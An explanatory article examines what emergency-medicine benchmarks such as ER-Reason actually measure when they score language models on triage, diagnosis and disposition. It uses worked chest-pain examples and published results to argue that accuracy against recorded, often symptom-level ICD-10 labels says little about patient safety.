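# Language models for emergency-department diagnosis: what benchmark accuracy does and does not show about safety

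## What must an emergency diagnosis achieve, and where could a language model help?

A hospital's emergency department takes patients without an appointment, at any hour and with any complaint. Its doctors usually have little time, incomplete information and no previous contact with the patient. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023).

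A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. Given a patient's notes, it can produce a likely diagnosis, a list of alternatives, an urgency rating or a recommendation to admit the patient or send them home. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with reference answers. A typical benchmark for emergency medicine contains notes from past visits, and a model scores a point when its diagnosis matches the one the treating doctor recorded. People cite the scores as evidence for or against using the models with patients. Whether they are good evidence depends on what an emergency diagnosis is meant to achieve.

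### One patient with chest pain

A 58-year-old man might walk into an emergency department with pressure in his chest that began an hour ago. Chest pain is the second most common reason adults visit American emergency departments, after injuries, and accounts for more than 6.5 million visits a year (Gulati, Levy et al., 2021, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain*).

A nurse sees him first and rates how urgent he is, a step called triage. In 94% of US departments the nurse uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (critical) to level 5 (non-urgent). The nurse works through its questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will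 take, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. A patient who needs several kinds is level 3, one kind is level 4, and none is level 5. Abnormal vital signs can then move the patient to a more urgent level. Active chest pain that might come from the heart is level 2 even in a patient who looks stable, so the man goes ahead of most people in the waiting room. The Emergency Nurses Association puts the accuracy of nurses' ratings at 59% overall and at about 43% for the question that identifies level 2 patients.

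Within ten minutes of his arrival, someone should record and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If it showed a pattern that points to a blocked coronary artery, the team would arrange to reopen the artery without waiting for anything else. His ECG is normal, which is reassuring but does not rule out a heart attack or unstable angina. According to Gulati and colleagues, up to 6% of patients whose heart attack or unstable angina is still developing leave the department with a normal ECG.

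Meanwhile a doctor takes his history, examines him and forms a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain what he has. The list includes acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, including heart attacks), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and a ruptured gullet. It also includes acid reflux and a strained chest muscle, which are much more likely. Each finding makes some of these conditions a little more or less likely. Tenderness when the doctor presses on the chest makes a heart cause less likely. A sudden ripping pain with unequal pulses in the limbs suggests dissection, but only about three in ten dissections produce unequal pulses, so equal pulses are only weak evidence against it.

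The most important blood test measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. A single very low result on a high-sensitivity test can exclude a heart attack only if the symptoms began at least three hours before arrival. His began one hour before, so he needs a second sample one to three hours after the first. The doctor can treat his pain in the meantime, but relief from nitroglycerin would not show whether his heart is the cause, because the drug also relieves spasm of the gullet.

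Both samples come back normal and a repeat ECG shows no change. The doctor combines these results with the patient's age, history and risk factors in a standard score that estimates his risk of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days. If the risk is below 1%, Gulati and colleagues consider it reasonable to send him home without admission or urgent heart tests. This decision about where he goes next is called the disposition. Finally, the doctor records a diagnosis with a code from the ICD-10, the standard classification of diseases. Nobody has found a cause, so the record reads "chest pain, unspecified", and a benchmark built from his visit would treat that phrase as the correct answer.

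### The worst comes first

Emergency doctors judge that visit by a different standard from most people, who would call it a failure because the man left without knowing what was wrong with him. In *Revisiting the Ten Commandments of Emergency Medicine*, Evans and Slovis (2021) write that the emergency physician's job is to avoid missing a dangerous diagnosis, not necessarily to find the correct one. Koyfman and Long (2025) note that medical students learn to list the most likely conditions first, whereas the emergency department's rule is "the worst first".

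Ranking diagnoses by likelihood and ranking them by urgency can give sharply different orders for the same patient. *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a teaching chapter from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM), describes a 71-year-old man with pain in his right flank. He probably has a kidney stone, but the first condition to consider is a ballooning of the abdominal aorta, because missing it could be catastrophic. A doctor who diagnosed a kidney stone without considering anything else would be right about most such patients but would still be practising badly.

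Dangerous causes are uncommon among people with chest pain. Gulati and colleagues report acute coronary syndrome in 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain. UCSF's *Chest Pain is Common but Actual Severity is Rare* (2016), which describes research led by the emergency physician Renee Hsia, gives 5.5% for all serious diagnoses. Most of the work is therefore ruling out dangerous causes, and it often ends without a named disease. Pedersen, Stengaard and colleagues (2019), in *Chest pain in the ambulance; prevalence, causes and outcome*, followed 10,033 ambulance transports for chest pain in one Danish region. Of these, 50.5% ended with no diagnosis of disease, and 0.4% of the patients in that group died within 30 days, compared with 4.6% of those with an acute cardiac diagnosis.

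Emergency visits often end without a specific diagnosis, and not only for chest pain. In *Acute patients discharged without an established diagnosis*, a Danish register study of 192,185 hospital courses that began in emergency departments, 50.7% of short stays ended with a nonspecific diagnosis. Thirty-day mortality was 0.6% after those stays and 0.8% after short stays that ended with a specific disease, and the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other illnesses, laboratory results and social circumstances. Mortality is a coarse measure, and doctors surely missed a disease in a few of these patients, but the figures make it hard to treat a vague final diagnosis as the sign of a bad visit. Haste doesn't fully explain these diagnoses either. In *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients*, 38.6% of the 505 patients still had only "non-specific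 chest pain" as their final diagnosis at the 30-day follow-up.

Looking for the most dangerous causes first has drawbacks. SAEM warns that it can lead to long workups and wasted resources, and that doctors may diagnose milder diseases late or miss them. Gulati and colleagues also criticize liberal testing when most causes are harmless, which is partly why they recommend fixed decision pathways. Such pathways have spared between 21% and 43% of eligible patients an admission or further tests. Emergency diagnosis therefore has to balance missing very few dangerous conditions against limiting unnecessary tests, while being specific enough to decide the patient's next test, treatment or destination.

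### Three jobs for a model

A language model could enter the man's visit at several points, and a mistake would do different damage at each.

A language model could rate a patient's urgency on arrival from the complaint, the vital signs and a line or two from the nurse. This doesn't require a diagnosis, and errors mostly affect how long people wait. Under-triage, a rating less urgent than the patient's true state, can leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns that the longer wait raises the chance of death or lasting illness. Over-triage makes other patients wait while staff attend to someone who could have waited. Human systems already lean heavily toward over-triage for chest pain, and few people would want a model to reduce that safety margin carelessly. In the Danish region that Pedersen and colleagues studied, dispatchers gave the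 top priority to 88% of chest-pain transports, and 13% of the patients proved to have an acute cardiac condition.

The model could instead provide a second opinion. The doctor would see the man, form a differential, and then compare it with the model's list. This could help because doctors sometimes fail to consider a condition, or settle on an answer early and stop looking. If the model suggested dissection to a tired doctor, it might save a life. Its errors would reach the patient only through the doctor. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a minute, but accepting one may displace a correct idea or lead to an unnecessary scan. A list that omits dissection may also reassure a doctor who had half suspected it. The harm therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the doctor accepts its output.

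Finally, a model could act without review, for example by cancelling the second troponin test or discharging the man. No doctor would be there to correct the model's errors or order a test it left out, so an omission would do as much damage as a false statement.

Hospitals have so far avoided that last arrangement. *AI in Emergency Medicine* (Harden, August 2026) describes AI tools at American emergency departments that write up notes, automate workflow, analyse images and monitor vital signs, generally in support of clinicians and not as independent decision-makers. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language technology for emergency care, of which 35 dealt with diagnosis and assessment and only five with triage. One paper collected its data alongside live care, while nearly all the others worked offline, using old records, simulations or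 synthetic data. None reported clinical use inside an emergency department's workflow. The survey would miss any product that a hospital bought and never wrote up, so some deployments may exist.

### What the scores count

A benchmark's reference label is the answer it treats as correct. Molina, Mehandru and colleagues (2026, *ER-REASON*) built the ER-Reason benchmark from emergency visits at one academic hospital. In ER-Reason, the reference label for the final diagnosis is the diagnosis the emergency doctor gave at the end of the visit. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first answer counts as correct.

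Sensitivity and specificity are older measures from the evaluation of medical tests, and each applies to one condition at a time. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative.

Suppose a benchmark includes 1,000 patients with chest pain. Fifty have acute coronary syndrome, roughly the proportion in American emergency departments, and 950 have something harmless. For simplicity, these are the only two labels. Two models each make ten mistakes.

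| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 50 with acute coronary syndrome | 40 | 50 |
| Correct among the 950 with a harmless cause | 950 | 940 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Sensitivity for acute coronary syndrome | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity for acute coronary syndrome | 100% | 98.9% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but in a department that followed their answers, Model A would send home ten people with a heart emergency, while Model B would keep ten healthy people for more tests. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. A program that answered "harmless" for everybody would miss every heart attack, yet it would score 95% on this benchmark and about 83% on a group like the 505 patients above, 16.8% of whom had acute coronary syndrome.

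Cardiologists hold their decision pathways to a numerical limit on missed disease. Gulati and colleagues report that pathways with risk scores have a sensitivity of 99% to 100% for heart attacks and for major cardiac events within 30 days, although their own comparison lists 92% to 95% for some pathways when doctors use the high-sensitivity troponin test. Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* addresses the same concern with a method for finding out when an AI system's decisions to rule a disease in or out meet a reliability target set in advance, which accuracy often does not show.

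### Harm with the tool and harm without it

Sensitivity is closer to what patients care about than accuracy is, but it still describes answers, and patients suffer or benefit from what happens next. Safety, properly speaking, concerns the expected harm to patients when staff use the tool in its actual setting, compared with care without it. Expected harm is the sum, over everything that could go wrong, of its probability times its severity:

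expected harm = Σ (probability of each bad outcome × its severity)

The tool improves safety if it lowers this sum. The sum should include unnecessary scans and longer waits for other patients, as well as missed heart attacks.

The harm from Model A's ten misses depends on how the department uses the model. If doctors reviewed its answers and caught eight of the misses, two patients would go home in danger. If the department discharged patients based on the model's answers alone, all ten would. Judging whether the model made things better or worse also requires knowing how many of the same fifty patients the doctors would have missed by themselves. That number is hard to get because, as UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed* points out, it is difficult to count conditions that the treating doctor did not think were there.

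The same tool can help in one place and do harm in another. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, examined a correction to software that searches clinical notes. On the benchmark, the correction improved six configurations and worsened seven, but one of those seven improved in all four tests on hospital data. Searching notes is very different from diagnosing chest pain, so these numbers do not apply to diagnosis. They do show that a change can worsen benchmark results yet improve results on a particular hospital's data.

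We can use a benchmark score to judge harm only if five conditions hold. The reference label must capture the decision that protected the patient. The scoring rule must accept answers that a doctor could safely act on and reject the others. The benchmark's patients, and the information available about them, must resemble those the model will meet in use. Missing a dissection must lose more points than missing a muscle strain. We must also know what staff do with the model's answers and how they manage without them.

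A higher score does not make any of this true. A model that matched every label in the file would output "chest pain, unspecified" for the 58-year-old man, but that match would not show whether the model would have ordered his second troponin test.

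## What does ER-Reason test, and how do models score on it?

ER-Reason tests models on three decisions about nearly 4,000 real emergency visits: how urgent the patient's condition is, what the diagnosis is, and where the patient should go next. An answer counts as correct if it matches what the hospital's staff recorded. In the benchmark's paper, the best model gave the recorded diagnosis code in about two out of five visits. That score means little without knowing what the model had to read and how well a program with no medical knowledge would do on the same records.

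### The records

Molina and colleagues took the records for ER-Reason from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. The records cover 3,984 visits by 3,437 adults between March 2022 and March 2024 and contain 25,174 notes, about six per visit. Patients came with 395 different complaints, most often abdominal pain, shortness of breath and chest pain. The project's web page mistakenly gives 3,984, the number of visits, as the number of patients.

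Only one note per visit, the emergency doctor's, describes the visit itself. The others come from an earlier hospital encounter and always include a discharge summary, sometimes with progress notes, specialist consultations, imaging reports or heart tests. Molina and colleagues kept only visits with a discharge summary on file, so these patients are probably sicker than usual for an emergency department. The hospital admitted about 58% of them.

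A model is unlikely to have memorized the answers in ER-Reason, which gives its records a clear advantage over exam questions. Exam questions circulate freely on the web and may end up in a model's training data. To get ER-Reason, researchers must complete training in handling patient data and ask its creators for permission. The scripts that Molina and colleagues supply for running the tests also send the notes only to companies that keep no copy of them.

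### Two versions of the benchmark

The first version of the ER-Reason paper appeared in May 2025, and a heavily revised version appeared in May 2026. Readers can easily confuse the numbers from the two versions.

The 2025 version had five tasks and tested four models: Llama 3.2 (a small model with 3 billion parameters), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Besides the three decisions, the models had to summarize a patient's history in one line and write out a differential diagnosis, a list of useful tests and a treatment plan. For 72 cases, software checked how many of the medical concepts in doctors' written reasoning also appeared in the model's. GPT-4o's answers contained 39% to 46% of them. However, an emergency physician who read 20 of GPT-4o's answers rated their clinical usefulness at 4 out of 5 or slightly higher on average, and found little invented content. One reader and 20 cases are weak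 evidence, but they show that a doctor can find an answer useful even when it overlaps little with the reference.

The current code from Molina and colleagues tests models on the three decisions. It also includes a new test, built from 194 of the visits, of how models' assessments change as evidence arrives. The code supports much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

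The revision also changed how the benchmark scores diagnoses, which matters most to anyone quoting the results. Both versions count exact matches with the recorded ICD-10 code. The 2025 version also used a looser measure based on Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCCs), groups of diagnoses that the American Medicare programme uses to adjust payments. All four models scored between 73% and 81% on that measure, which the paper interpreted as a sign of correct reasoning at a clinically meaningful level. Llama 3.2's results give reason to doubt this interpretation, because it matched the HCC in 73.44% of visits but the exact code in only 2.66%.

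Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, found a likely reason when they tested their own model on the benchmark. The conversion table assigns an HCC to only about 30% of the diagnoses, both the doctors' and the models'. The score therefore covers a small and unrepresentative share of the visits, and Shen and colleagues declined to use it as their main measure. The 2026 version of ER-Reason replaces HCCs with CCSR categories, which group ICD-10 codes into roughly 530 clinical categories. Its best score under ordinary prompting is 45%. The older figure of about 80% still circulates in the first version of the paper, but it does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

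### What the model reads

In the prompts printed with the 2025 version, the acuity task gives the model only a few words on the complaint, the patient's age, sex and race, and the vital signs. The model must answer with one of five terms, from "Immediate" to "Non-Urgent", which correspond to ESI levels 1 to 5. The reference label is the level that staff assigned at triage. Those staff could also see the patient, and might have noticed that a man with unremarkable vital signs was grey and sweating.

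For disposition, the 2025 prompt adds a description of the patient's current condition and notes from the past. The model selected those notes in a preliminary prompt that listed the kinds on file. It then had to pick one of twelve outcomes. Admission and discharge account for about 95% of the visits, and several of the others have little to do with medicine, such as "Eloped", which means the patient left without telling anyone. Doctors also decide whom to admit partly by how many beds are free, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the benchmark contains nothing about beds, staffing or local rules. No model could score 100% on this task, and an answer that differs from the label is not always a mistake.

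The diagnosis task gives the model much more information. In the 2026 version, the model reads the emergency doctor's note from the visit. Such notes normally end with the doctor's conclusions, so the benchmark removes the final section and redacts the name of the diagnosis from the rest.

Even after the cut, the note reflects a doctor's thinking. The note for the 58-year-old man with chest pain would include both troponin results and the second ECG because someone had thought to order them. Molina and colleagues observe that emergency notes often explain which conditions the doctor considered and why. Redacting the words "pulmonary embolism" would not hide that the doctor ordered a scan of the lung arteries and started a blood thinner. The task therefore tests whether a model can interpret a workup that a doctor has largely finished. Deciding what the workup should contain is a separate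 skill, and arguably matters more for keeping patients alive.

### Scores that need no medicine

A program that gives every patient the same answer, which scored 95% on the invented chest-pain benchmark, would also score above 50% on two tasks using these records. Staff rated about 55% of the patients ESI 3, so a program that always answered "ESI 3" would score about 55% on the acuity task. One that always answered "Admit" would score about 58% on disposition. The four models in the 2025 version did not score much higher.

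| | Acuity | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every patient | 54.8% | about 58% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| o3-mini | 62.7% | 63.1% |

Llama 3.2 did worse than the constant answer on both tasks, and GPT-3.5 did worse on disposition. The best of the four models, o3-mini, made about 17% fewer errors than the constant answer on acuity and 12% fewer on disposition. All four models are now old, so these results don't show how a current model would do. But even for a newer model, a score of 65% on either task would be less impressive than it looks, because a program can get much of that score by always giving the same answer.

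Like the constant programs, o3-mini favoured the most common answers. It rated 74% of patients "Urgent" (ESI 3), compared with 55% for staff, and never used the two least urgent levels. It predicted discharge for about 15% of patients, while the hospital had discharged 37%, so it missed the discharge in at least 22 of every 100 visits. The 2025 paper calls this a risk-averse strategy. That description fits the disposition answers, but choosing the middle acuity level more often can also mean rating very sick patients too low.

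The nurses' ratings used as acuity labels are also often wrong. If the San Francisco nurses are right 59% of the time, the Emergency Nurses Association's overall figure, a model that always identified the patient's true urgency would match the recorded level only 59% of the time and score lower than o3-mini. The accuracy of these particular ratings is unknown, but above some point, a higher score on this task means that the model has learned to reproduce the staff's mistakes.

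### Diagnosis scores

In the 2026 paper, GPT-5.2 Thinking has the highest diagnosis scores under zero-shot prompting, where the model gets instructions and the case but no worked examples. It matched the exact ICD-10 code in 39.91% of visits and the CCSR category in 45.09%. Molina and colleagues supply codes for 3,964 of the visits. If all of these visits were scored, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 38.4% to 41.4% for the exact code and 43.5% to 46.6% for the category. The real intervals are slightly wider because some patients appear more than once.

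Few of the model's misses are near misses, with the right disease and the wrong variant. Scoring answers by about 530 clinical groups instead of tens of thousands of exact ICD-10 codes raises the score by only five points, so in about nine out of ten misses the model's answer belonged to a different group. Some of these must be real diagnostic errors. In others, the doctor wrote down a symptom and the model named a cause. For example, "chest pain, unspecified" and acid reflux belong to different groups, so a model that answered "acid reflux" for a patient with the first label would be marked wrong under both scoring rules, even if the patient had reflux.

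The 2026 paper also reports results for step-back prompting, in which the model first works out the general principles that bear on a problem and then applies them to the case. On the same patients and labels, this raised the best scores to 44.20% for the exact code and 49.18% for the category, a gain too large to be sampling error. Scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and a hospital that worded the request differently could get a different score.

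Whether 45% or 49% is low also depends on how often a second emergency doctor, given the same shortened note, would choose the same diagnosis as the first. Half of all short emergency stays in the Danish register ended in a nonspecific diagnosis, so two competent doctors could easily agree on a patient's care but record different diagnoses.

### A figure of 87%

Another table in the 2026 paper covers the stages of patients' visits and lists a "workflow accuracy" of 87% for high-acuity patients. This is far above anything in the main results, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models do best on these patients.

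If the 87% figure meant a correct CCSR diagnosis, it would be very hard to reconcile with the main results. Suppose that high acuity means ESI 1 and 2, and that these patients made 40 of every 100 visits. (They can't have made more than 45, since staff rated 55 as ESI 3.) At 87% accuracy, the model would diagnose 35 of them correctly. GPT-5.2 Thinking was correct in 45 of every 100 visits overall, which leaves 10 correct diagnoses for the other 60 patients, or 17%. The model would have to be five times as accurate on the sickest patients as on everyone else. The figure would be at least as hard to reconcile if it meant getting urgency, diagnosis and disposition all right for the same patient, because the model would still have to diagnose at least 87% of the high-acuity patients correctly.

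The documentation from Molina and colleagues doesn't define a correct case for the 87% figure. It lists the inputs to the analysis script, which are the saved answers from all three tasks, the diagnosis codes and the CCSR groups. The figure may reflect disposition, since hospitals admit most of their sickest patients and a model that leans toward "Admit" will usually agree with the record, but that is a guess. Either way, the 87% should not be quoted as diagnostic accuracy.

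### Do newer models score higher?

In two 2026 papers, overlapping teams of researchers tested newer models on ER-Reason's diagnosis task. The papers used different selections of visits and different rules for counting an answer as correct.

*GuideSkill* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 360 test cases and required the model to give the right three-character ICD-10 category. These categories are broader than full codes; K35, for example, covers every form of acute appendicitis. The study excluded cases whose label could not be reliably converted or did not name a single disease. Its training and test sets together contain 1,595 of the benchmark's 3,984 visits. Shen and colleagues drew 1,000 visits without that filter, let the models answer in free text, and had another language model (an LLM judge) decide whether each answer meant the same as the label.

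| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 360 cases, ICD-10 category | GPT-5.4 | 42.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.4% |
| Shen and colleagues, 1,000 cases, LLM judge | Kimi-2.6 | 34.4% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3% |
| | GPT-5.0 | 33.7% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 25.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 24.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scores 14 points higher in one test than in the other, a wider gap than that between any two models in the same half of the table. The difference comes from the choice of cases, the instructions and the scoring, so comparing these scores with GPT-5.2 Thinking's 39.91% and 45.09% can't show whether models have improved. In the test by Cao and colleagues, which has 360 cases, scores have a margin of error of about five points either way, too wide to separate GPT-5.4 from Qwen.

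Higher scores are possible with help. Cao and colleagues had a language model turn published clinical guidelines into short programs, one for each disease category. Faced with a patient, the model under test lists five possible diagnoses in order. The program for each one then checks the patient's findings against the guideline's criteria and grades the support on a four-step scale from "not supported" to "confirmed". The final ranking gives equal weight to the model's order and the program's grade:

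score = ½ × (1 / position in the model's list) + ½ × (grade, from 0 to 1)

A second choice that the program grades "confirmed" gets ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, so it overtakes a first choice graded "compatible", which gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = 0.67. With these programs, GPT-5.4 rose from 42.2% to 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 41.1% to 47.2%. Cao and colleagues then revised and extended the programs with labelled cases, including 1,235 from ER-Reason, after which GPT-5.4 reached 55.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 50.6%.

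Most of GPT-5.4's gain thus came before the system had seen any labelled ER-Reason case. This is encouraging, because that part of the gain can't have come from copying one hospital's habits. The gain from training on the cases themselves is harder to interpret. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on cases and their final labels, without explanations, its ER-Reason score rose from 39.4% to 46.9%. On 55 questions from a benchmark not used in training, it got 10 right, compared with 12 before training. A difference of two questions is noise, but there is no sign that the model had become better at diagnosis in general. It may have learned mainly which words San Francisco's emergency doctors choose when they close a record.

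The same models perform very differently on other medical tests. Of the four large models that Shen and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4 had the highest score (88.9%) on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, but the lowest on ER-Reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 48.1% on MedQA but beat DeepSeek-V4 by ten points on ER-Reason. GPT-5.4 found the right category for 42.2% of the ER-Reason cases and, under the same scoring rule, for 93.6% of a set of hospital patients with acute abdominal disease. That set had only five possible categories, each a definite disease, while the 360 ER-Reason cases had 130 categories.

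ER-Reason's labels explain part of the gap, along with the difficulty of real emergency medicine and its long, untidy notes. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating model agents on three datasets. DeepSeek did far better than the smaller models on average, but on ER-Reason it scored 21.3% and the smaller MedGemma scored 22.5%. The researchers attribute this to ER-Reason's reference diagnoses, which are often broad and name a symptom, such as "fever, unspecified fever cause", while the other two datasets name a disease. A model that names a specific cause is marked wrong when the doctor's label gives only the symptom.

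## When is a correct diagnosis too vague to act on?

A benchmark marks a model correct when it matches a doctor's diagnosis of "chest pain, unspecified," but how useful that diagnosis is depends on what was done before it was made. It is a reason to send the patient home if two troponin tests have come back normal, but before any testing it only repeats the patient's complaint.

### What the doctor writes down at the end

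Molina and colleagues excluded visits with no specified primary diagnosis from ER-Reason, but this doesn't remove vague labels such as "Chest pain, unspecified." A visit with that label counts as having a specified diagnosis because a doctor chose the label.

Emergency doctors choose a diagnosis when the patient has to leave the department, whether or not they have found the cause. For admitted patients, this diagnosis is a working conclusion at handover. Ward doctors may find the cause the next day, but the emergency diagnosis stays the same.

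Billing also affects which diagnoses are recorded, and the codes can be much coarser than what the doctor knew. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission, taken from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database. Their labels are the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit, which hospital staff coded afterwards. Grouping the data's 13,172 diagnosis titles into three-character ICD-10 categories leaves only 2,152. One category, for fractures of the wrist and hand, covers 210 diagnoses, including broken fingertips and broken wrists, which need different treatment.

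The R codes in ICD-10, which are for symptoms, signs and abnormal test results that no other chapter covers, are only a rough guide to which labels are vague. They include "Chest pain, unspecified" (R07.9), fever, fainting and abdominal pain. Low back pain is also a symptom, but its code is in the chapter on muscles and bones. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood to keep the organs alive, has an R code even though it isn't a vague finding.

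Symptom-level labels are common in emergency care, as the Danish register suggests. Molina and colleagues don't report how many ER-Reason labels are symptoms, but later work on the benchmark suggests a rough upper limit. Cao and colleagues used a language model to filter the visits for their own tests, telling it to reject "symptoms only" diagnoses, and kept about 40% of them. If the filter caught every symptom, at most 60% of the benchmark's labels are symptom-level. The true share is probably well below that, because the model was also told to reject cases for several other reasons.

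### Vague words can settle the next step

A diagnosis is specific enough to act on if a clinician can use it to decide on the next test or treatment, or where to send the patient. One way to check is to list the conditions the diagnosis leaves open and see whether they all require the same next step. If they require different steps, even a correct diagnosis is too vague, but if the step is the same for all of them, a more precise diagnosis would not yet change the patient's care.

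By this test, some labels that sound vague are usable. "Pneumonia, unspecified", which Molina and colleagues use in their prompt to show the answer format, doesn't name the germ, but a doctor can usually choose an antibiotic without knowing it. Cao and colleagues print an ER-Reason case of a 26-year-old woman who had recently given birth and came in with blood in her urine. Her label is "tubulo-interstitial nephritis, not specified as acute or chronic". ICD-10 also uses that category for kidney infections that nobody has described further, and a doctor who suspects a kidney infection knows what to do about it.

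The same diagnosis can be too vague to act on at one point in a visit and specific enough at another. When a man arrives with chest pain, "chest pain, unspecified" could mean a heart attack or a tear in the aorta. Doctors give blood thinners for a heart attack, but those drugs can kill a patient with a torn aorta. Four hours later, tests have made both very unlikely. The remaining possibilities, such as acid reflux or a strained muscle, can wait for an appointment with his own doctor, so the same diagnosis is now enough to support sending him home.

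Doctors have good reason to use symptom-level labels at that point. A doctor who writes "acid reflux" without evidence gives the next doctor a reason to stop looking. If the man comes back two days later with worse pain, a colleague who reads "chest pain, unspecified" will know that nobody has found the cause. The similar death rates after specific and nonspecific diagnoses in the Danish register are roughly what we would expect if most nonspecific labels followed a reasonable search for dangerous causes.

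The case is weaker when a model produces the label. A doctor's "chest pain, unspecified" comes with a note and test results, and colleagues can ask the doctor about it. ER-Reason requires one ICD-10 code and its name, and Molina and colleagues forbid explanations, alternatives or any other text. A model therefore can't answer "chest pain, unspecified, provided the second troponin is normal", even though that condition makes the answer safe. The answer also doesn't show whether the model considered and dismissed the dangerous causes.

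When the doctor's note includes two normal troponins, a model that gives a symptom as its diagnosis may have interpreted the case very well. But it would get the same score if its answer didn't depend on the troponins at all. A hospital that wanted to use the model an hour earlier, before the results came back, would need to know whether the answer depended on them.

### Three men, one label

Suppose three men come to the same emergency department, each about an hour after his chest pain began. None of their cases is unusual.

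Allen, the 58-year-old man from the first section, goes home after a full set of tests comes back normal. Nobody finds out what caused his pain, and it doesn't return.

Baker has a normal ECG and one normal troponin test. The department is full, he feels better, and the doctor discharges him without the second test. The first test was done too early to rule out a heart attack. Baker is having one, and an ambulance brings him back that night.

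Cole has the same tests and results as Allen and also goes home. Four days later, a band of blisters appears across the left side of his chest. He has shingles, which can hurt for days before a rash appears.

| | Allen | Baker | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin tests | Two, both normal | One, too early to rely on | Two, both normal |
| Recorded diagnosis | Chest pain, unspecified | Chest pain, unspecified | Chest pain, unspecified |
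| Actual cause | Never found | Heart attack | Shingles |
| Reasonable to send him home? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model answers "chest pain, unspecified" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Model names the actual cause | Not possible | Wrong | Wrong |

A model scores 100% if it gives the recorded answer for all three men, even though the recorded answer for Baker was a dangerous mistake. It scores lower if it answers "heart attack" for Baker, which was correct and would have led a doctor who took it seriously to keep him for the second test. "Shingles" was also the correct answer for Cole, but he had no rash, so a model that gave it would have been right by luck.

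The label alone doesn't distinguish these men. A careful reader could tell them apart from their notes, which show that Baker had only one troponin test, or from follow-up, since Baker came back within a day. A benchmark that recorded whether each patient returned or died within 30 days would expose some cases like his. A doctor would still need to judge which of those patients had left too early and which, like Cole, had a condition nobody could have recognized at the time.

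### Did the evidence support the label?

Even a label that names a disease may not have been knowable from the record when the patient left the department. Li and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by having a language model judge whether the record up to the moment of admission supported each recorded diagnosis. A diagnosis was "supported" if a specific finding backed it directly, such as a blood test, a scan report or an abnormal vital sign, and "partially supported" if the evidence was indirect, such as a drug the patient already took at home.

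Of the 242,729 recorded diagnoses, 32.7% were supported, 37.0% partially supported and 30.4% unsupported. Four clinicians checked the model's judgements for 1,000 visits, and at least three of the four agreed with it in 76% of cases. Direct evidence is evidently hard to distinguish from indirect evidence, but the overall pattern is probably right.

The 30% figure reflects gaps in the record available to the model more than guessing by doctors. Only 16% of visits had laboratory results time-stamped before admission, and the file contained almost nothing of what the doctor saw and heard at the bedside. Some patients had arrived from another hospital, where a scan had already shown the problem. A model that sees only the record can't fairly lose points for missing a diagnosis that the record doesn't support, so Li and colleagues base their main scores on the supported diagnoses alone.

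These scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that match a recorded one, and recall is the share of recorded diagnoses that the model finds. The F1 score is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues also asked a clinician to diagnose 1,000 of the patients from the same records.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
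|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Clinician (1,000 visits) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the benchmark's cases | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A small model trained on this hospital's records beat an experienced clinician by a wide margin, but few people would conclude that it is the better diagnostician. The clinician listed an average of 2.6 diagnoses per patient, while the records contained about 1.4. Some of the extra diagnoses were presumably mistakes. Others would have been conditions worth ruling out, which never appeared on the bill if the treating doctor did rule them out. The trained model learned to give about 1.2 diagnoses per patient, close to the number in the records. Li and colleagues warn against reading agreement with their labels as clinical adequacy.

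The same pattern appears in six conditions that need urgent treatment, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke. The clinician found 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings matched the record. The trained model found only 54% of the cases, but 78% of its warnings matched the record. Claude Opus 4.8 found 85% of the cases but gave many more warnings. In a random sample of 200 visits, it warned of one of these conditions in 46 visits, but only 14 visits had one on record.

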